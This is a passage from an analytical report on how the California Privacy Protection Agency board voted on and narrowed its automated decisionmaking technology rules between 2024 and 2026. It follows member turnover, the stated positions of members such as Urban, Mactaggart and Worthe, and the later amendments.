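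On November 8, 2024, the board voted 4–1 to open formal rulemaking, with Mactaggart opposed. The California Privacy Protection Agency recorded all five members as present. National Law Review's *Navigating California’s Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2024) listed automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) among the day's major rulemaking subjects.

| Member | December 2023: revise the draft | March 2024: prepare the package | November 2024: open formal rulemaking |
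|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Le | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worthe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mactaggart | Yes | No | No |
| De la Torre | Yes | No | Had left |
| Liebert | Not yet appointed | Not yet appointed | Yes |
| Result | 5–0 | 3–2 | 4–1 |

No member who voted in both March and November changed sides. The extra yes vote came from the Senate's seat, where de la Torre had opposed the March step and Liebert supported the November one. His vote did not commit him to the rules' wording, which the board could still change after the comment period.

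Le's prediction about who would comment was already coming true. In March, five of the sixteen people who spoke on the draft represented business groups. The November transcript, which covers the whole agenda, lists speakers from more than two dozen business groups and about ten privacy, consumer, labor and civil liberties organizations.

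## The unanimous votes of 2025 and what new members changed

Public comment on the ADMT rules closed on February 19, 2025, and the board discussed the comments on April 4. Nonnecke had replaced Le by then but missed the discussion. The roll call in CPPA's *California Privacy Protection Agency Board Public Meeting* (2025) lists her as absent, and Worthe twice referred to four members later that morning. Those four (Urban, Worthe, Mactaggart and Liebert), who had all voted on the earlier draft in November 2024, gave staff instructions on the definition of ADMT.

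The agency had received 630 submissions. About 430 came from a letter-writing campaign that supported the draft, about 165 from industry groups and 13 from civil society organizations. Urban doubted that counting submissions was useful, since 56 labor and civil society groups had joined in a single letter. The California Chamber of Commerce made the objection that came up most often at the meeting, which was that the ADMT rules turned a limited privacy law into "broad AI regulation" (CalChamber, 2025).

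Mactaggart opened with a motion to pause the rules while staff wrote a public report on six possible legal challenges. Critics said that the risk assessments and the notices to consumers would compel speech, and that the audit rules were too prescriptive. They also said that the agency had invented the term "behavioral advertising", that the rules would destroy advertising by businesses to their own customers, and that the statute's brief mention of ADMT could not support such extensive rules. Mactaggart added that the agency itself had estimated that the rules would cost $3.5 billion and eliminate 98,000 jobs.

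Urban replied that staff had considered legal risk from the beginning, and Laird said the board had received confidential advice on it several times. Worthe suggested working through staff's questions first and then assessing the risk in whatever was left. Mactaggart agreed to wait.

Worthe also went further than Mactaggart's motion and proposed taking ADMT out of the regulations altogether, though he had voted for the draft in both March and November 2024. He did not believe that voters in 2020 had meant the agency to regulate AI, and he thought it easier to tighten rules later than to loosen them. He distrusted the economic forecasts, which ranged from a $30 billion loss in gross state product to a $280 billion gain. (The transcript attributes some of these remarks to Mactaggart, but the speaker says he "wasn't there" when the law was written, so he must be Worthe.) Urban pointed out that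 the statute requires rules on ADMT, so dropping them would create a new legal risk.

### Staff's six questions

Staff asked the board about the definitions of "ADMT" and "significant decision," behavioral advertising, profiling people at work, in education and in public, training ADMT, and the risk assessment documents that businesses must send to the agency.

They offered three definitions of ADMT. The broadest, which civil society groups favored, would have covered even software that only assists a human decision. The narrowest, which industry favored, covered only software that makes decisions without human oversight. The middle option, which borrowed from Colorado and the EU, excluded software if a person who understood its output took a real part in the decision.

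Nobody argued for the broadest option. Urban quickly accepted the middle option, and Worthe liked a tighter rule that the board could expand later. Mactaggart still preferred to start from Colorado's wording. Kristen Anderson, a staff attorney, told him that under the middle option a business with a qualified human decisionmaker would fall outside the ADMT requirements, and he replied, "That's better." Liebert waited to hear Mactaggart's view before joining the consensus.

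Urban would not go as far as industry wanted. She described a doctor at a health insurer who made 60,000 claim decisions in a month by approving what a program had prepared. A rule limited to "solely" automated decisions would miss that case, because a human had technically made each decision. Mactaggart agreed that the rules had to cover it.

On significant decisions, staff listed five possible cuts, and the board accepted four: the words "access to", insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods or services. The members disagreed about the fifth, the allocation of work. Mactaggart wanted to delete it, citing a company's figure of 660 million work assignments in California in a year. Liebert wanted to see examples first, and Worthe thought labor groups might have something important to say. Urban mentioned gig workers who had been dropped from a platform without learning what information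 the decision was based on. Staff agreed to consider treating gig workers and permanent employees differently. Worthe also asked whether a hotel stay counted as housing, and staff promised clearer definitions of housing, health care and financial services.

The discussion of advertising was more confused. The draft covered ads based on a consumer's profile, even those a business showed its own customers, but excluded ads based only on what a person was looking at. Mactaggart thought other provisions would bring ordinary ads back under the rules, because someone who never saw a hospital's ad might claim the hospital had denied them "access to" health care. Urban told him he was misreading the draft. Staff said deleting "access to" would address much of his concern and offered to exclude advertising explicitly.

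Urban had raised the possibility of removing behavioral advertising from the rules before the board reached the question. She also asked whether the rules would still cover profiling without it, as the statute requires. Staff answered that the agency did not have to use all of its authority. Liebert later said that all four members had agreed to remove behavioral advertising, and Worthe wanted the exclusion to be unmistakable.

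The draft's training provisions applied to any business that used personal information to train ADMT "capable of" certain uses. Worthe compared this to giving someone a speeding ticket for owning a fast car. He wanted the duty to depend on what the business was actually doing, and he wanted every mention of artificial intelligence removed. Mactaggart said "less is more". Urban suggested deleting the references to AI from the risk assessment rules, and Liebert asked to settle the definitions before deciding on training.

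### The text that all five supported

All five members, including Nonnecke, attended the next meeting, on May 1, according to CPPA's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025). The board voted 5–0 to send the revised text out for more comment. It adopted the rules 5–0 on July 24. They had been in development for more than four years, according to Sidley's *California Privacy Protection Agency Advances Substantial Rulemaking* (2025).

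The Office of Administrative Law approved the package on September 22, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Thompson Coburn's *California's 2026 CCPA Regulations*. Businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the ADMT requirements.

Under the adopted rules, software is ADMT only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking. A company can avoid the ADMT duties by having a person review the output along with other relevant information, provided that person knows how to interpret the output and has authority to change the decision. If a recruiter uses a program's ranking but assesses the applicants in this way, the program falls outside the rules, and the applicants lose the rights to opt out, to be told about the program, and to ask how it treated them.

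The list of significant decisions now covers finance, housing, education, employment and health care, and excludes advertising. Behavioral advertising, profiling people in public, and training automated systems no longer trigger ADMT duties. The risk assessment rules still cover certain profiling of workers and students, and training for specified purposes. Businesses must send the agency summary information about their assessments and produce the full documents on request. The board also dropped a proposed requirement to notify consumers after an adverse decision (Privacy World, *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty*, 2025).

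Two changes to the rules explain Mactaggart's yes votes. The new definition made the distinction between human and automated decisions that he had wanted since 2023, and the advertising provisions he most disliked were gone. He did not get everything he wanted, since the notices and risk assessments that critics called compelled speech remained, but he had never opposed all regulation of automated decisions.

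Urban conceded more, but in April she still rejected the claim that the agency lacked authority for the broader draft. She argued that using personal information to discriminate against people was a privacy harm. She treated the cuts as a choice about how much of its authority the agency should use, so her vote for the narrower text doesn't show that she had adopted Mactaggart's view of the law.

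The members could still split over an important decision shortly before they voted unanimously on ADMT. On May 1, Urban announced that they had chosen Kemp as executive director by a vote of 4–1.

### Changing one seat at a time

| Seat | March 2024: prepare the package | November 2024: open formal rulemaking | May 2025: send out the revised text | July 2025: adopt the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
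| Governor (chair) | Urban: yes | Urban: yes | Urban: yes | Urban: yes |
| Governor | Worthe: yes | Worthe: yes | Worthe: yes | Worthe: yes |
| Attorney General | Mactaggart: no | Mactaggart: no | Mactaggart: yes | Mactaggart: yes |
| Senate | De la Torre: no | Liebert: yes | Liebert: yes | Liebert: yes |
| Speaker | Le: yes | Le: yes | Nonnecke: yes | Nonnecke: yes |
| Result | 3–2 | 4–1 | 5–0 | 5–0 |

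The March 2024 motion also covered risk assessments, and the later motions covered a larger package that included cybersecurity audits. The table omits votes on data broker rules, such as the unanimous vote that Privacy World reported from the November 2024 meeting.

Two votes moved from no to yes. The Senate's seat changed hands between March and November 2024, and its new member voted yes where the previous member had voted no. Mactaggart, who kept the Attorney General's seat, made the vote unanimous by switching to yes after the text was changed. Nonnecke's arrival did not change the count, because Le had already been voting yes.

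Liebert's appointment did not decide the November vote. If de la Torre had stayed and voted no again, Urban, Le and Worthe would still have carried the motion 3–2. A second no was more likely than a yes, because she had objected in March partly to the board going ahead without Mactaggart, and he was still opposed in November.

Worthe's appointment mattered more. His seat had been empty until August 2023, and if it had still been empty in March 2024, the motion would have failed 2–2. That would probably have delayed the rules, perhaps by only a few months, rather than ended them. Liebert joined the board the following month, and if he had supported the draft then as he did in November, he, Urban and Le could have passed the motion 3–1.

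The board didn't need either new member's vote to adopt the rules in 2025, though turnover may have affected whether the final vote was unanimous. If Le had stayed and opposed the narrower text, the board would have adopted it 4–1. If de la Torre had also stayed and voted no, it would still have passed 3–2, because Urban, Worthe and Mactaggart, who had all served since before the first split, now agreed.

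The main weakness of these tests is that they hold the text constant, when a different member could have changed the draft before the vote. Le matters most here because he had defended the broad definition more fully than anyone and had worked on the subject for years. He could have formed a majority with Urban and Liebert to keep the definition covering software that was a "key factor" in a human decision. Nobody argued for this at the April meeting, and Nonnecke was not there.

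Still, Le would have had to persuade both Urban and Liebert. Urban accepted the middle definition before Mactaggart had finished discussing it, and Liebert welcomed the cuts to significant decisions. Le had thought the comments might bring him closer to Mactaggart. His presence might have saved part of the old text, such as the right to know about software that influences a human decision, but probably not the old definition.

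### Why the rules became narrower

Members of the majority were already open to changing the draft before Le left. In April 2025, Worthe reminded Mactaggart that moving the rules forward had never committed the board to continue if it was unhappy with them. The narrowing was therefore not a sudden reversal by a new board, although the majority's willingness to revise doesn't explain why almost every revision went in the same direction.

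The business comments explain that better. All four deletions the board accepted from the list of significant decisions came from options that staff had drawn from public comments, and Liebert mentioned the concerns of companies like Amazon when he supported one of them. Worthe's example of a restaurant ad in Los Angeles also came from a comment letter. Civil society groups had proposed a definition too, and staff put it before the board, but no member took it up. Industry had raised similar objections in 2024 without getting its way, so the change also depended on having members who were ready to act on the comments.

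Mactaggart had repeated his objections for more than a year, and by April he had an ally in Worthe, whose change of position is the most important in the record. With those two wanting large cuts, the broader draft could survive only if Urban, Liebert and the Speaker's appointee all supported it. Turnover did affect the text through Mactaggart, but he was appointed in 2022, well before the first split. Without him, there probably would not have been the same campaign against the definition.

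Cost clearly mattered to Worthe, but he complained that the estimates were too uncertain to use, which is more a reason for caution than evidence that the rules would do harm. Fear of lawsuits is a weaker explanation. Dropping behavioral advertising directly answered two of Mactaggart's six objections, and a narrower definition left fewer businesses with a reason to sue. But the board kept the notices and risk assessments, which critics had singled out for a First Amendment challenge and which a board guided mainly by legal risk would have examined more closely.

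Political pressure came from both the Legislature and the Governor. In February 2025, toward the end of the comment period, a bipartisan group of legislators wrote to the agency arguing that it had no authority to regulate AI. The letter could have influenced the April discussion, in which Mactaggart complained of regulating AI "through the back door of privacy" and several members said they did not want to conflict with the Legislature's work. Business groups were making the same argument, so the letter's effect cannot be measured separately.

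Newsom wrote to the board on April 23, warning about unintended consequences and costs to the state's technology industry. The four members had told staff to narrow the rules 19 days earlier, so his letter cannot have caused those instructions, though it gave members another reason to stand by them at the May vote eight days later. He may have shared his views privately before the April instructions, and two of the four members, Worthe and Urban, were his appointees. But they responded quite differently to the draft. Worthe wanted ADMT removed, while Urban defended the agency's authority and insisted that the statute required some rules.

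### The amendments of November 2026

The board that met on November 5 and 6, 2026 had two members who had not voted on the ADMT rules, Hamer and Ozer. Its agenda included amendments to nine sections of the regulations, including the two that contain consumers' main rights over ADMT. Section 7221 gives consumers the right to opt out of ADMT used for a significant decision, with an exception for businesses that offer a human appeal. Section 7222 gives them the right to learn how the system worked, what output it produced about them, and what part a human played in the decision, according to Privacy World.

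Most of the package instead concerned browser signals that tell websites not to sell or share a person's information. The board had told staff in August to prepare those rules, according to WSGR's *CalPrivacy Authorizes Rulemaking on Opt-Out Signals, Raises Data Broker Fees* (2026). The proposal would name one such signal, Global Privacy Control, in the regulations and require businesses to obey a signal before starting to track a visitor to sell or share data.

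The agency opened formal rulemaking on December 4. Only the board can approve that step, so a majority almost certainly voted for it in November, but the announcement from CalPrivacy (2026) gives no tally and doesn't show how Hamer or Ozer voted. The announcement describes no change to the right to opt out of ADMT or the right of access, but it mentions technical revisions for clarity and consistency, which probably account for the amendments to sections 7221 and 7222.

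A yes vote from Hamer or Ozer would therefore be weak evidence that either agrees with the 2025 compromise. Comments on the amendments close on January 20, 2027, 19 days after businesses must start complying with the ADMT rules. The board must then vote again before it can adopt the amendments.
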